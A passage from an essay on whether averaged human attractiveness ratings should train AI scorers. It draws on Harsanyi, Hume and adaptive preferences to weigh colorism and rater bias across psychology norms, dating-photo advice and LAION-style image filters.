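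A more practical worry is that whoever runs the filter will impose their own preferences. Harsanyi also wanted to replace people's actual preferences with the "true" ones they would have if they were fully informed, calm and reasoning carefully. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, argues that excluding rash or excited choices makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers could abuse such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. Fair-minded dissent could also be lost without bad intentions, since LiveBeauty's rule for removing outlying ratings does not distinguish it from prejudice.

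Keeping every rating is not neutral either, because someone has already chosen the raters, the question and the formula. A filter adds another decision, which people should be able to see. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends reporting what developers exclude, who decided this, and whether the rule suppresses some populations more than others. Builders of face datasets can also publish the raw average next to the adjusted one. If a model must give lighter and darker versions of a photograph the same score, nobody has to decide which raters were prejudiced.

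Preferences can also reflect what people have had to put up with. Sen and Williams note that someone living under an oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may not desire it because of inexperience or social conditioning. In the same book, the philosopher Jon Elster compares such preferences to those of the fox who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. Colorism among darker-skinned people is slightly different, because a person who has learned to prize light skin may go on wanting it, whereas the fox stops wanting the grapes. But in both cases the preference is poor evidence that the situation that produced it is fair.

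A description of what people think should include these preferences. Using them as a standard is harder to justify, because if a hierarchy taught people to admire light skin, their ratings would then be used to support that same hierarchy. Ratings don't show where a taste came from. It would also be condescending to assume that every darker-skinned person has absorbed the hierarchy, since three quarters of the students in Amd's survey in the South Pacific wanted to keep their own skin tone.

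### Are some judges better than others?

In his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste", David Hume proposed relying on good judges instead of counting everyone. His standard was the joint verdict of critics with good sense, delicate perception, practice, wide experience comparing works and freedom from prejudice. Conitzer and colleagues raise a modern version of this question, whether some raters should count more than others. Elections normally satisfy anonymity, meaning that swapping two voters' ballots doesn't change the result, but a developer might want to give experienced raters more weight. Baidu did something like this when it chose trained raters for its image scorer.

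Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* to explain delicate perception. Two men taste a wine, and one detects a hint of leather while the other detects iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. Some judgments about pictures can be checked in a similar way. A skilled retoucher may spot that someone has narrowed a jaw, and the original photograph will prove it, but nothing could prove in the same way that a face is attractive.

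Hume allowed that people of different ages and temperaments can prefer different writers without being at fault, and attraction seems to vary at least as much. There is therefore little reason to give expert raters' opinions more weight on whom other people should find attractive, though experts are a sensible choice for judging focus, lighting or signs of editing.

### Five conditions and three uses

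We can draw five conditions from these arguments to check before training on an average. An average used as a description mainly needs a stated population and a good sample of it, while one used as a standard that affects people's opportunities should come close to meeting all five.

| Condition | Norms for psychology experiments | Dating-photo adviser | Filter for training images |
|---|---|---|---|
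| The population is stated | Usually | If users choose the audience | Rarely |
| Disagreement is mostly noise | No, but this does little harm | No | No |
| Raters represent those affected | If they resemble the participants | Partly | No |
| No shared bias on a trait the task should ignore | Depends on the experiment | A smaller problem within one person's photos | Doubtful |
| Consequences are limited | Usually | Yes | No |

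Psychologists use average ratings, or norms, to choose photographs for experiments, for example to make two sets of faces equally attractive. They need to know how a group will respond on average, so differences in individual taste matter little if the panel is large enough. However, the instructions given to raters limit how the averages can be used. Because of its instructions, the Chicago Face Database's averages are suitable for matching faces within a racial and gender group but not between groups.

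Biases that raters share should usually stay in these norms, because the participants in the experiment are likely to have them too. Studies of discrimination are an exception. Suppose a researcher testing whether employers favour lighter skin matches light-skinned and dark-skinned faces on average attractiveness. If the raters penalised dark skin, the dark-skinned faces with the same average must be more appealing in other ways. Employers may respond to those features, in which case the experiment will understate the discrimination.

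A dating-photo service such as Photofeeler helps people choose among pictures of themselves. The user wants to know how strangers will generally react, so a group's average rating is relevant if it comes from the group the user hopes to attract. A bias about someone's usual skin tone affects all of that person's pictures, so it matters less when the service compares them with one another. Lighting can still bring that bias into the comparison, if the service keeps recommending the picture in which the user looks palest.

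The mean may also be the wrong summary for this purpose. Suppose everyone gives one photograph a 3, while 30% of people give another a 5 and the rest give it a 2. The means are 3.0 and 2.9, so the adviser would recommend the first. But if only people who answer 5 send a message, the second photograph gets all the messages. The share of high ratings would be more useful here and is easy to calculate from the same data.

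Users can ignore the advice, which limits the harm from a bad score. The same service would need a much stronger justification if it sold the scores to a dating app that used them to decide whose profiles to show. The app would then be comparing different people, most of whom never asked for a score, and shared biases would no longer largely cancel.

An aesthetic filter for image training data has the weakest case of the three. Hardly anyone would deliberately choose the LAION predictor's raters, mostly photography contest voters and AI enthusiasts, to represent the public. The filter affects the people whose pictures it removes and everyone who later uses the generator. Most of them never see a score, so they can't dispute it. A strict cut-off also magnifies any bias in the scores. The audits disagree about which groups the scorers favour, so a developer can't assume that a particular group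 will lose out or that none will.

Averages could still be useful for the narrower question of whether a picture has technical faults such as blur, compression damage or watermarks. Developers could write guidelines for identifying these faults, then average several annotators' answers. Most of the remaining disagreement would probably be mistakes, and averaging reduces their effect. The developers should still test the trained filter on lighter and darker versions of the same photographs and count whose photographs pass the cut-off. Whether to filter by style depends on the generator's purpose. A company that makes an anime generator can reasonably filter for anime if it tells users so. For a general-purpose generator, it would make more sense to keep pictures in many styles and let users ask for the one they want.
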